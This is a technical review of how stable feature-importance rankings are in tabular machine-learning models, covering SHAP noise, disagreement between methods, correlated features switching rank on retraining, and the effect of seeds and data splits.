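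These results are for single rows, whereas most published top-k lists average over many, which removes much of the noise that differs from row to row. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) ranked the features of random forests using SHAP values from only 50 rows. On the five tables with more than five features, the top-5 list shared an average of 4.6 to 5 features with a list based on up to 600 rows.

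Averaging across rows does less to reduce noise from the background sample, because analysts normally use the same sample for every row. A sample with too many smokers shifts the scores of all patients together. An analyst can measure the remaining noise by repeating the whole global ranking with new background samples. An experiment with 20 retrained MLPs, described later, includes a control for scoring noise.

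### Testing whether the top ranks are real

An analyst can test whether the gap between two scores is large enough to trust, instead of repeating the scoring and counting changes in the ranking. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents such tests for scores that are averages of random samples. One example is Shapley Sampling, which puts the features in random order, records how much the prediction changes when a feature is added, and averages over many orders. The spread of these changes gives each score a standard error.

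The leading feature needs a stricter test than an ordinary comparison, because it may lead only by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore calculate how surprising its score would be given that it came first. When the runner-up is its closest challenger statistically, the test reduces to

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}} > z_{1-\alpha/2}$$

where $\hat\phi_1$ and $\hat\phi_2$ are the two scores, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard errors, and $\alpha$ the accepted error rate. For $\alpha$ = 5% the threshold is 1.96. Scores of 0.30 and 0.24, each with a standard error of 0.02, give 2.12 and pass. If the runner-up scored 0.25, the ratio would be 1.77 and the order would remain unverified. Halving a gap quadruples the number of samples needed to confirm it.

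To verify an order, the procedure tests the leading feature against all the others, then the second feature against all those below it, and so on until a test fails. If three features pass before it stops, the order of those three is correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A separate procedure verifies a top-k set for a $k$ chosen in advance. It compares every feature in the set with every feature outside it but does not test the order within the set, so it suits a claim about "the five main predictors".

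Goldwasser and Hooker tested both procedures on small neural networks for five datasets, with 30 rows from each and 50 scoring runs per row. They treated the most common result as correct. With $\alpha$ at 5%, no row had a wrongly verified ranking or set in more than 4% of runs, and with $\alpha$ at 20% the highest rate was 12%. The theory assumes independent, normally distributed scores. Kernel SHAP violates independence because it estimates all the scores from the same subsets, but its error rates also stayed within the limits.

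The procedures often verified few ranks. On German Credit, with $\alpha$ at 5%, they failed to verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the rows, and the median number of verified ranks was one. These runs used the software's default number of subsets, so default settings often cannot support a published top-5 order for a single prediction.

Sampling until the test succeeds makes a false success more likely, because each repeated test is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. When a pair of features fails the test, StableSHAP discards its samples and draws new ones, concentrating on features whose order is unclear. SPRT-SHAP uses a stricter test that remains valid however often the analyst repeats it. StableSHAP kept the error rate for top-5 orders within the chosen limits of 10% and 20%. SPRT-SHAP could verify top-5 sets on all five datasets,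 but the full order on only one. The reported error rates cover only rows where verification succeeded in at least 90% of attempts, so they don't show how often an analyst would get an answer.

The guarantee covers one trained model, one scoring method and one definition of an absent feature, so it does not extend to a retrained model. If two features switch order between models, as tumour measurements often did in the study by Caraker and colleagues, then with enough samples the test could confirm one order in one model and the opposite order in the next, and both results would be correct. More sampling makes a given model's ranking precise but no more likely to hold after retraining.

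### Different scoring methods on one network

Two scoring methods can rank the features of one network differently, even without sampling error. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They compared methods on German Credit and on COMPAS, a table of US criminal records used to predict reoffending. The methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, and they disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression.

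Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS and attributed it mainly to the baseline, the values a method compares each row with. One of their simulated outcomes adds up several features, including $X_1$, which averages 0, and $X_2$, which averages 2 but has the same spread and effect. If a network learns this perfectly, a method with a baseline of zero gives $X_2$ a mean absolute score of about 2.0 and $X_1$ a score of 0.8. With the average row as the baseline, both score 0.8. A plain gradient gives both a score of 1. The network is the same in all three cases, but $X_2$ ranks above $X_1$ only with the zero baseline.

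Data preparation can change the ranking without changing what the network has learned. Koenen and Wright tested this by simulating tables with 12 equally important features and measuring how closely each feature's scores followed its true effect from row to row. When they centred each numerical column on zero and scaled it to a standard spread, the zero baseline equalled the average, and most methods agreed. Without centring, methods with a zero baseline became less accurate and less consistent, especially for nonlinear effects. Using the average row as the baseline largely corrected this.

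Categorical features have the same problem. Numbering the categories 1, 2, 3 and 4 imposes an order they don't have and makes zero an arbitrary reference. Methods with a zero baseline did better with one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own yes-or-no column. The researchers then added up the column scores to give each original feature a single score.

The best method also depended on the task. Plain gradients were poor at recovering a feature's contribution to a particular prediction. But when Koenen and Wright simulated 20 features, ten of them irrelevant, gradients separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly for linear effects, even with little training data. Methods that approximate Shapley values by averaging over many baselines were the most reliable overall. Methods with a single average baseline matched them on individual contributions but were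 clearly worse at picking out the relevant features.

That last result limits the claim that the methods mostly agree. A correlation calculated separately for each feature stays the same if a method doubles all of that feature's scores, but doubling them can move the feature up the ranking. The simulations also left out correlated features and interactions, which are common in real tables and are another source of disagreement between scoring methods.

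Choosing a Shapley-based method does not settle the matter. Kim and colleagues applied six of them to MLPs on five tables and compared each top-5 list with the one from ordinary interventional SHAP. The table shows the average number of shared features, out of five:

| Method | Air quality | Bike sharing | California housing | Concrete strength | Energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional SHAP | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
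| SAGE | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Shapley effects | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Baseline Shapley | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 3.6 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

The methods divide different quantities among the features or treat absent features differently. SAGE divides the model's accuracy, and Shapley effects divide the variance of its predictions. Baseline Shapley replaces absent features with fixed reference values, while Shapley–Taylor also accounts for interactions between pairs of features. Conditional SHAP, the observational version of SHAP described earlier, agreed least with ordinary SHAP on three of the five tables and tied for least on the other two.

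Chance overlap inflates some of these numbers. The housing, concrete and energy tables have eight features each, so two random top-5 lists would share 3.1 features on average. Conditional SHAP and ordinary SHAP agreed only slightly more than that on those tables. But some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, because the comparison does not show how closely two runs of ordinary SHAP would agree.

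*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) reports closer agreement. It splits a model's predictions into the effects of individual features and the effects of their interactions, then ranks features by the average size of their individual effects. Across five datasets, the rank correlation with SHAP averaged 0.91 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.93 for MLPs, with a low of 0.76. This is compatible with the results for the six methods, since a high correlation over all features still allows one or two changes in a top-5 list.

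Even when the model stays the same, the top-k ranking can change in one or two places. A comparison between models might report a difference of about that size as its main finding, so it needs to score every model in the same way.

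## Why correlated features change places when a model is retrained

Even with a fixed scoring method, retraining can reorder features, most easily when two of them carry nearly the same information. A model can rely on either one with almost no loss of accuracy, so small chance differences in training determine which ranks higher.

Suppose an outcome equals $x_1 + x_2$, where both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The best linear model gives each feature a weight of 1. Another model uses weights of 1.3 and 0.7, so its predictions are off by $0.3(x_1 - x_2)$. The two features are nearly equal in most rows, which keeps the error small:

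$$0.3^2 \times \mathrm{Var}(x_1 - x_2) = 0.09 \times 2(1-0.95) = 0.009$$

The outcome has a variance of 3.9, so the second model leaves only 0.23% of it unexplained, but $x_1$ now ranks clearly first. If the features are normally distributed, its mean absolute SHAP value is 1.04, against 0.56 for $x_2$. Permutation importance gives the same order, since shuffling $x_1$ raises the error to 3.35 and shuffling $x_2$ raises it to 1.01. Weights of 0.7 and 1.3 leave just as little variance unexplained and reverse the ranking. If the features were uncorrelated, the same shift in weights would leave 9% of the outcome's variance unexplained.

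Ordinary training can easily produce such a shift. Suppose the outcome also contains random noise with variance $s^2$, and an analyst fits a linear regression to $n$ rows. From one sample of rows to the next, the difference between the two estimated weights has a standard deviation of about

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n(1-\rho)}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. With 100 rows and a noise variance of 1, this is 0.63, so weights of 1.3 and 0.7 would be an unremarkable result.

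### How often two models disagree

If score gaps are normally distributed, as in the earlier formula, then $p = \Phi(\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap. The flip rate $2p(1-p)$ therefore depends only on the ratio $\Delta/\sigma$.

| Δ/σ | One model gives the majority order | Two models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
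| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 2 | 98% | 4% |

Suppose the true weights in the example are 1.1 and 0.9, so that $x_1$ matters slightly more and the mean gap is 0.2. With a noise variance of 1 and new rows for each model, the flip rate is 47% for 100 rows, 27% for 1,000 and 4% for 4,000. If the correlation were 0.5 instead of 0.95, the flip rate would be 27% with only 100 rows.

Imbalanced outcomes and missing values can have the same effect as fewer rows. Caraker and colleagues simulated ten features in two groups of five and trained 30 boosted models for each setting. When features in the same group had a correlation of 0.8 and the two outcomes were equally common, 7 of the 20 within-group pairs had a flip rate above 10%. When one outcome was five times as common as the other, all 20 did. In a similar simulation with a correlation of 0.9, deleting 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable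 pairs from 12 to 20.

The normal approximation works fairly well for boosted trees. In the breast cancer data, a standard test found no clear departure from normality for 412 of 435 feature pairs. The approximation works badly for the lasso because a lasso score can jump between zero and a large value.

### Why no ranking can satisfy every good model

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues turn this disagreement into a theorem. It concerns three properties of a feature ranking:

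- The ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's score for $j$ is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model.
- It is complete if it places one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that one of the models under consideration, $f$, scores $j$ above $k$, and another, $f'$, scores $k$ above $j$. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. If it holds, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to every model.

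Suppose such a ranking exists. Because it is complete, it places one of the two features higher, say $j$. Because it is stable, it also places $j$ higher for $f'$. But $f'$ scores $k$ higher, so a faithful ranking must place $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking places $k$ higher instead, the same argument with $f$ gives a contradiction. In the two-feature example, $f$ and $f'$ are the models with weights (1.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.3).

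The proof does not use correlation, SHAP or trees. Its conclusion nearly restates its assumption, as the paper acknowledges when it compares the result with Arrow's theorem on voting. It is harder to determine when good models disagree and how often, since the theorem applies even if only one model disagrees with a thousand others.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. The core theorem assumes only the two opposing models. The full formalisation contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, some of which describe how boosting divides its splits among correlated features. The check also revealed two contradictions in an earlier version of the axioms. Lean guarantees that the later results follow from the axioms, but only experiments can show whether real boosted trees behave as the axioms describe.

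An analyst has to give up one of the three properties. Reporting one model's ranking gives up stability, while imposing a fixed order contradicts some models' rankings. The remaining option is to allow ties, which produces the partial orders discussed later.

### When the order really is a coin flip

The paper's abstract describes the ranking of collinear, or strongly correlated, pairs as a coin flip. The proof of a 50% flip rate also assumes that the two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns leaves the joint distribution of all the features and the outcome unchanged, and that the training procedure treats all columns alike. Under these assumptions, every model has a counterpart with the two features' roles exchanged, which has the same expected error and is equally likely to result from training. If exact ties never occur, each order has a probability of one half.

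Features can be strongly correlated without being interchangeable. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a US lender, applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86. But age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs.

Their simulations with two features also separate the effect of correlation from that of equal importance. When the features had equal effects, boosted models reversed their ranking 50% to 53% of the time at every correlation from 0.5 to 0.99. When the effects differed by 0.2, the flip rate was 0% at correlations of 0.5 and 0.7, 19% at 0.8 and 48% at 0.9. A second set of runs in the same paper produced no flips at 0.9 with the same difference, so the exact correlation at which flips begin is uncertain.

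Two uncorrelated features can also change places if their effects are exactly equal, because the mean gap between them is then zero. Correlation raises $\sigma$, which allows features with unequal effects to change places too.

The 50% figure also depends on each model having new training rows. In any one table, chance makes one of two interchangeable features slightly more predictive, and models trained on those rows will tend to rank it higher. In the breast cancer data, 102 of 435 feature pairs were unstable when 50 boosted models shared training and test rows, and 162 were unstable when each model had its own split. Some of that increase may come from scoring the models on different test rows.

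### Boosted trees and the first feature chosen

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that fitting each tree to the errors left by earlier trees favours whichever correlated feature the early trees happen to use. They call this first-mover bias.

They illustrate it with an outcome that equals feature $A$ plus noise, and a second feature $B$ that has a correlation of $\rho$ with $A$. Single-feature regressions stand in for trees:

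1. The first step fits $A$ and adds a fraction $\eta$ of the fit, the learning rate, to the model.
2. The remaining error is $(1-\eta)A$ plus noise.
3. Fitting $A$ to this error would now gain $(1-\eta)^2$, while fitting $B$ would gain $\rho^2(1-\eta)^2$.

The second step therefore selects $A$ again. At a correlation of 0.9, the gain from $A$ is 1.23 times the gain from $B$. But this choice is correct, not arbitrary, because only $A$ affects the outcome here.

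If both features matter equally, choosing one gives the other the advantage at the next step. In the example with outcome $x_1 + x_2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, one step on $x_1$ leaves an error whose covariance is 1.755 with $x_1$ and 1.765 with $x_2$, so the next step chooses $x_2$. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that this simple form of boosting alternates between the features. They attribute the concentration in real boosted trees to threshold splits, interactions in deeper trees and the random selection of columns for each tree.

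The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from their experiments on 5,000 simulated rows with ten groups of five equally important features. At a correlation of 0.9, the leading feature's share of its group's importance rose steadily as a single model grew more trees. The share stayed flat when the researchers instead averaged independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

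Comparing whole rankings gives less convincing evidence. When the correlation between features was 0.9, the average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.938 for a model with about 15,000 trees and 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model. But the large model also scored lower when the features were uncorrelated (0.955 versus 0.972), and it predicted less accurately. Most of the difference between the two models therefore can't come from correlated features.

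### How lopsided the scores become

For gradient boosting, Caraker and colleagues also predict how far the first feature's score will exceed that of a correlated partner. They assume that scores are proportional to the number of splits on each feature. Once the trees have used the first feature, only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the second feature's variance is new information. With $T$ trees, they assign $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits to the first feature and $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$ to the other, so the ratio is

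$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

They then measured the ratio of split counts in models with 100 trees:

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 |

The prediction is too low at weak correlations and far too high at strong ones. A corrected formula, $1/(1-\alpha\rho^2)$, works better for trees with one split. The factor $\alpha$ is about 0.64, the share of a normally distributed feature's variance that one split can capture, so the formula gives a ratio of 2.06 at a correlation of 0.9. For trees of depth 3, correlation hardly matters. No such correction fits trees of depth 10, whose ratio is above 2 even at weak correlations.

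The derivation also assumes a small learning rate, but the measurements used a rate of 1. SHAP importance is only loosely proportional to split counts. In the breast cancer models, importance per split varied between features by about 35% of its average for trees with one split and 66% for trees of depth 6. Caraker and colleagues describe the ratio as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

Two correlated features can change places on retraining as easily when the ratio of their scores is 1.3 to 1 as when it is 5 to 1. The ratio does, however, affect whether both make the top-k list. Suppose the pair has a combined score of 0.30 and the cut-off is 0.10. At a ratio of 1.3, the features score 0.17 and 0.13, and both make the list. At 5.26, they score 0.25 and 0.05, and one drops out.

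### When boosting repeats the same arbitrary choice

A boosted ranking can also look stable because the software makes the same arbitrary choice every time. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, all 50 seeds gave identical rankings. They then trained 50 models on different random 80% samples of the rows, keeping the seed fixed and XGBoost's own sampling off, and 45 feature pairs became unstable.

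A reply in the online discussion *Why does sklearn tree model "split" feature importance within identical features?* suggests that scikit-learn, a popular Python library, chooses arbitrarily between two equally good splits. According to an answer in a course forum, *Collinearity and Gradient Boosted Machines*, the library's faster boosting routine breaks such ties without randomness, by always taking the first feature it examines. With two identical columns, the ranking would then repeat exactly but reflect only the order of the columns.

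### Lasso

The lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda(|w_1| + |w_2|)$. Weights of (1, 1), (1.3, 0.7) and (2, 0) all have the same penalty, so only a small difference in error separates them. If two columns are identical, every split of the total weight between them is equally good.

*Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) reports that when several features are highly correlated, which ones the lasso keeps is almost arbitrary and can change with small changes in the training data. *Random lasso* (2011) combines selections from different samples. Since the lasso should select different members of a correlated group on different samples, the combined selections can recover most of the group. The predictions are more stable than the set of selected features. *Dual Lasso Selector* (2017) explains that the lasso's weights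 may not be unique when features are highly correlated, but the solution to its dual problem is. That solution corresponds to the model's errors, so every optimal set of weights gives the same predictions on the training rows.

The elastic net adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights, which is 2 for weights of (1, 1), 2.18 for (1.3, 0.7) and 4 for (2, 0). This penalty pulls the weights of correlated features together, so the model tends to keep or drop them as a group. However, according to *Random lasso*, the elastic net handles correlated features poorly when their true effects differ, especially if those effects have opposite signs.

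Caraker and colleagues go further and treat the lasso as keeping exactly one feature from each correlated group, which makes the ratio of scores infinite at any positive correlation. They did not test this, and it does not always hold. With unlimited data and $\lambda = 0.1$, the lasso in the two-feature example gives both features a weight of $1 - \lambda/(1+\rho)$, or about 0.95. The lasso drops one feature only if the penalty is strong enough or the sample is uneven enough.

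### Random forests

A random forest grows its trees separately, so one tree's choice does not influence the next. If 100 trees each choose at random between two interchangeable features for their first split, each feature is chosen about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5. With 10,000 trees, each is chosen about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50. The ratio of the two features' scores therefore approaches 1 as the forest grows.

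When correlated features have nearly equal importance scores, a small difference decides which one ranks higher. Adding trees removes the noise from the random seed, but not the small difference between the features that is due to chance in the training rows. That difference may reverse in a new sample, and the features then change places.

Forests' rankings can correlate highly even when their top features differ, as simulations in the first-mover paper by Caraker and colleagues show. At a correlation of 0.9 between features, the rankings from repeated forests had an average Spearman correlation of 0.978, higher than the tuned boosted model's 0.958. But the average overlap between top-5 lists was only 0.375 for the forests, against about 0.55 for the boosted model. The forests also predicted less accurately, and Caraker and colleagues suggest that this explains the lower overlap.

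### Neural networks

In a neural network, the random starting weights can decide which of two correlated features ranks higher. The simplest example is a single linear unit that learns $x_1 + x_2$ from two such features, starting with weights of 0.3 and −0.3. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 halves the error in the sum of the weights about every three steps, because that error affects every prediction. The difference between the weights barely affects the predictions, so it takes about 138 steps to halve.

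After 20 steps, the weights are about 1.26 and 0.72. The unit predicts almost perfectly, but the feature whose weight happened to start higher still ranks first. Starting the weights at −0.3 and 0.3 reverses the ranking. Enough training would close the gap, but analysts often stop once accuracy no longer improves.

No formula comparable to the boosting ratio exists for real networks, which have many nonlinear units. Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem to networks only on the condition that training makes one feature in each group dominant. The next section covers their experiment with 20 MLPs.

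### Whether a different importance score helps

Conditional SHAP, which spreads credit among correlated features, might seem to solve the problem. For the model with weights of 1.3 and 0.7, it does bring the mean absolute scores much closer together, from 1.04 and 0.56 to 0.85 and 0.80. But $x_1$ still ranks first. For any linear model with two normally distributed features of equal variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\phi_1) - \mathrm{Var}(\phi_2) = (1-\rho^2)(w_1^2 - w_2^2)$$

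where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the conditional SHAP values. The feature with the larger weight therefore always ranks higher, and the flip rate is exactly the same as for ordinary SHAP. Conditional SHAP may still make a top-k list more stable, because the lower-ranked feature is less likely to fall below the cut-off.

Caraker and colleagues prove a more general version that also applies to conditional SHAP when two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure. Their experiment on this point is weaker than the proof because it compared two settings of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for computing SHAP values on tree models, and they acknowledge that neither is a definitive test of conditional SHAP.

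Permutation importance was less stable than TreeSHAP in Caraker and colleagues' breast cancer experiment, with 396 unstable pairs out of 435 against TreeSHAP's 180. Of those 180 pairs, 175 were also unstable under permutation importance. The researchers take this as evidence that correlation, not the scoring method, causes the flips. However, about 164 would overlap by chance, because permutation importance made almost every pair unstable.

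### A survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, mostly from a standard machine-learning benchmark, to find out how common the problem is. They trained 20 boosted models on each dataset, changing only the seed, and examined every pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. They counted a pair as unstable if at least three of the 20 models ranked its two features in the opposite order from the majority.

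Of the 77 datasets, 71 had at least one such correlated pair, and 52 had at least one unstable pair. That is 68%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 77%. The result depended heavily on the number of features:

| Number of features | Datasets | With an unstable pair |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 34 | 12 (35%) |
| 20 to 99 | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| 100 or more | 14 | 13 (93%) |

Part of this pattern comes from the measure itself, because a dataset counts as unstable if any one pair in its ranking is unstable, and tables with more features contain many more pairs. The unstable pair may also consist of two unimportant features that no one would report. The survey did not measure how often the top feature changes, although Caraker and colleagues write in their introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets. It also did not measure changes in top-k lists or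 compare correlated pairs with uncorrelated ones.

The survey describes 68% as a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. If 10% of all possible models would rank a pair against the majority, the survey had only a 32% chance of flagging it. But the survey can also produce false alarms. A pair with only 5% dissent has a 7.5% chance of being flagged, so a table with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm if the pairs were independent.

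The number of datasets with an unstable pair also depended on the model settings. Among eight of the datasets, five had an unstable pair under the original settings, four with deeper trees, and six with shallow trees and a high learning rate. The survey is good evidence that retraining often reverses the order of at least one correlated pair, particularly in tables with 20 or more features, but it does not estimate how often a published top-5 list would change.

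## Retraining the same network with a new seed or a new training split

Retraining a network can change its feature ranking even when the table, scoring method and architecture stay the same. The cause may be the training seed or the training split. Experiments often change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which one changed a feature's rank.

### What the seed changes

The seed sets the network's starting weights. Two trained networks can have entirely different weights and still compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any prediction or importance score. Rankings change only if the networks compute different functions. This can happen because training quickly corrects whatever affects the predictions and leaves the rest close to its starting value, as with the linear unit in the previous section. A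 network with thousands of weights and a few hundred training rows has many combinations of weights that barely affect its accuracy.

The seed also sets the order in which training uses the rows. Training software usually updates the weights after each small batch of rows, and each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a different order leads to different weights. With 700 rows, batches of 32 and 100 passes through the data, the software makes about 2,200 updates.

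Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random share of the hidden units at each update so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. All the units are active after training, but their weights still reflect which ones were off at each step. Using all the training data in every update removes some of the randomness between runs. Claborne and colleagues had little enough data to do this, so only the starting weights and dropout varied between their runs.

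### Identical labels, different gradients

An early result on this problem concerned gradients. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that two classifiers can give every possible row the same label although their gradients differ almost everywhere. The proof starts with any yes-or-no classifier and any unrelated function $g$ that is continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable. It then builds a second classifier:

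1. Divide the space of possible rows into regions where the original classifier gives a single label.
2. In each "yes" region, add a constant to $g$ that lifts it above zero. In each "no" region, subtract a constant that pushes it below zero.
3. In a narrow band along each boundary, shrink the result towards zero so that the pieces join without a jump.

The sign of the new function reproduces the original labels. Adding a constant does not change a function's gradient, so outside the bands, which can be arbitrarily narrow, the new function has the same gradient as $g$.

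Suppose the original classifier predicts "yes" whenever $x_1$ is positive, regardless of $x_2$. With $g = \sin(x_2)$, the new function is $\sin(x_2) + 1.1$ where $x_1$ is positive and $\sin(x_2) - 1.1$ where it is negative. The labels still depend only on $x_1$, but the slope along $x_1$ is zero away from the boundary, so a plain gradient score ranks $x_2$ first there.

Other importance scores don't follow the gradient here. If $x_1$ is positive half the time and $x_2$ is symmetric around zero, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is 1.1 or −1.1 in nearly every row, and the SHAP value of $x_2$ never exceeds 1 in size. SHAP therefore ranks $x_1$ first. Permutation importance based on labelling errors is identical for the two classifiers because they assign the same labels. The theorem is a reason for caution about plain gradients, but it doesn't show that every kind of ranking is arbitrary or that ordinary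 training would produce such a pair of classifiers.

Black and colleagues therefore also trained two sets of 500 real networks for each table. Networks in the first set differed only in their starting weights, while those in the second had the same starting weights but training data that differed by a single row. For 24 networks at a time, they compared the five features with the highest gradient scores on the same test row. As a baseline, they compared the top five features for different test rows within one network.

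| Dataset | Top five shared, new starting weights | Top five shared, one training row changed | Baseline: different test rows, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 27% | 49% | 20% |
| Adult (income) | 83% | 89% | 46% |
| Seizure | 12% | 25% | 14% |
| Warfarin dose | 67% | 92% | 37% |
| Taiwanese credit | 76% | 91% | 55% |

On German Credit, two networks shared on average between one and two of their top five features. On the seizure data, two networks' rankings for the same patient's recording were no more alike than one network's rankings for two different recordings. Accuracy gave little indication of this instability. Across seeds, the Taiwanese credit networks had a mean accuracy of 82.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but about one of the top five features still differed between networks.

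The German Credit figures need careful interpretation because the networks disagreed about predictions as well as features. For 57% of test applicants, at least two of the 24 networks gave different labels. One-hot encoding had also turned 20 features into 61 columns, so two columns from the same original feature could displace each other and count as a disagreement.

All of these are gradient scores for single rows, whereas most applied papers report global SHAP rankings. Later work has filled much of that gap. Hwang and colleagues made a similar comparison with SHAP, as described earlier. The most detailed evidence on global rankings comes from an experiment with 20 networks.

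### Twenty networks on the breast cancer data

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 MLPs on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, whose 30 features form 435 pairs. They ranked each network's features by mean absolute SHAP value and counted the feature pairs with a flip rate above 10%. As a control for scoring noise, they scored one trained MLP 20 times, each time with a new random sample of background rows.

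| What varied | Pairs flipping more than 10% of the time | Average flip rate | Flip rate of worst perimeter and worst area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MLPs | 380 of 435 (87%) | 28% | 40% |
| One MLP rescored, 50 background rows | 47 (11%) | 3% | 0% |
| One MLP rescored, 200 background rows | 18 (4%) | 2% | 0% |
| 50 XGBoost models | 162 (37%) | – | 48% |

Retraining made about eight times as many feature pairs unstable as rescoring with 50 background rows did. This ratio compares counts of pairs, so it does not mean that retraining contributed eight times as much variance. It also comes from a single rescored network, and another might have had more features with nearly equal scores. But the gap is wide enough to rule out background sampling as the main cause of the instability. Worst perimeter and worst area, which describe the largest cell nuclei in each sample, never switched order when only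 the background rows changed.

The comparison with XGBoost is weaker because the researchers scored the two kinds of model differently. They used Kernel SHAP, which has sampling noise, for the networks and exact TreeSHAP for the boosted trees. They also compared 20 networks with 50 boosted models. The control suggests that sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference between 87% and 37%, so the networks were probably less stable on this table, but how much less is uncertain. A fair test would apply Kernel SHAP to both, with the same background data and test rows.

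Caraker and colleagues attribute the 87% to random starting weights, but they also describe drawing a new training and test split for each seed, so this figure is not purely a seed effect either. For XGBoost, as the previous section reported, far fewer pairs were unstable when all the models shared the same rows. Caraker and colleagues did not repeat that check for the MLPs. They also did not report how often the top five features changed, and many of the 380 pairs may involve features ranked too low to be published. For the two correlated features they single out, the networks were slightly more consistent than the boosted trees.

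Other networks have given much steadier rankings. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) retrained models with new seeds on elite football data and compared their SHAP rankings. The average Spearman correlation was 0.909 for MLPs and 0.990 for random forests. A Spearman correlation of 0.909 usually corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.74, whereas an average flip rate of 28% implies a tau of 0.44 at most. In both studies the networks' rankings varied more than the tree models', but by very different amounts, so the 87% is not typical of neural networks.

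### New training rows

A new split changes which rows the model learns from, so its effect should shrink as the table grows. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), an audit of educational datasets, fits that expectation. Ma and Zhang made 100 random splits of each dataset, with 80% of the rows for training and 20% for testing. On three of the datasets, they tracked how much the importance scores changed between splits. The scores were linear regression coefficients and random forest impurity importances, which add up how much branching on a feature improves the trees' sorting of the outcome. They did not track scores from neural networks.

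The table gives the coefficient of variation of the forest scores, which is the standard deviation across splits divided by the average.

| Dataset | Rows | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| OULAD (online courses) | 32,593 | below 0.12 for the top ten features |
| UCI Student | 649 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Higher Ed | 145 | 0.18 to 0.41 |

If two features have average scores of 0.10 and 0.08, and their scores vary independently with a coefficient of variation of 0.1, two models will rank them in opposite orders 11% of the time. With a coefficient of variation of 0.3, this rises to 42%.

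The linear models followed the same pattern. On OULAD, the coefficients of the top ten features had standard deviations of at most 0.007, and none changed sign. On Higher Ed, the standard deviations reached 0.134. Unlike the forest figures, these two numbers are not directly comparable, because Ma and Zhang appear to have standardised only the features, and the outcome runs from 0 to 1 in OULAD and from 0 to 7 in Higher Ed.

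The datasets differ in more than their number of rows. OULAD includes assessment scores, which come close to determining whether a student passes, so a few features should rank highest in any split. On Higher Ed, linear regression explained only 4% of the variance in grades on held-out students, so its unstable coefficients are unsurprising. The forest's instability is more informative because the forest explained about half of the variance and its scores still changed by up to 41%. Ma and Zhang call this part of their work exploratory, and they did not report how often the top-k lists changed.

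Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, used neural networks to predict coronary heart disease in 4,434 people from the Framingham Heart Study. The inputs were sex, age, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index. All the networks had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. For an ensemble, they trained many such networks, each on its own bootstrap resample. A resample has as many rows as the training data but is drawn with replacement, so some rows appear several times and others not at all.

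Diastolic and systolic pressure were the two most important of the six features in one network of the ensemble, but ranked at the bottom in some of the others. The two pressures tend to rise and fall together, so a network can rely more on one and less on the other with little loss of accuracy. That alone would not put both at the bottom. Age or the other features must also carry some of the same information, or the pressures must contribute little to the prediction.

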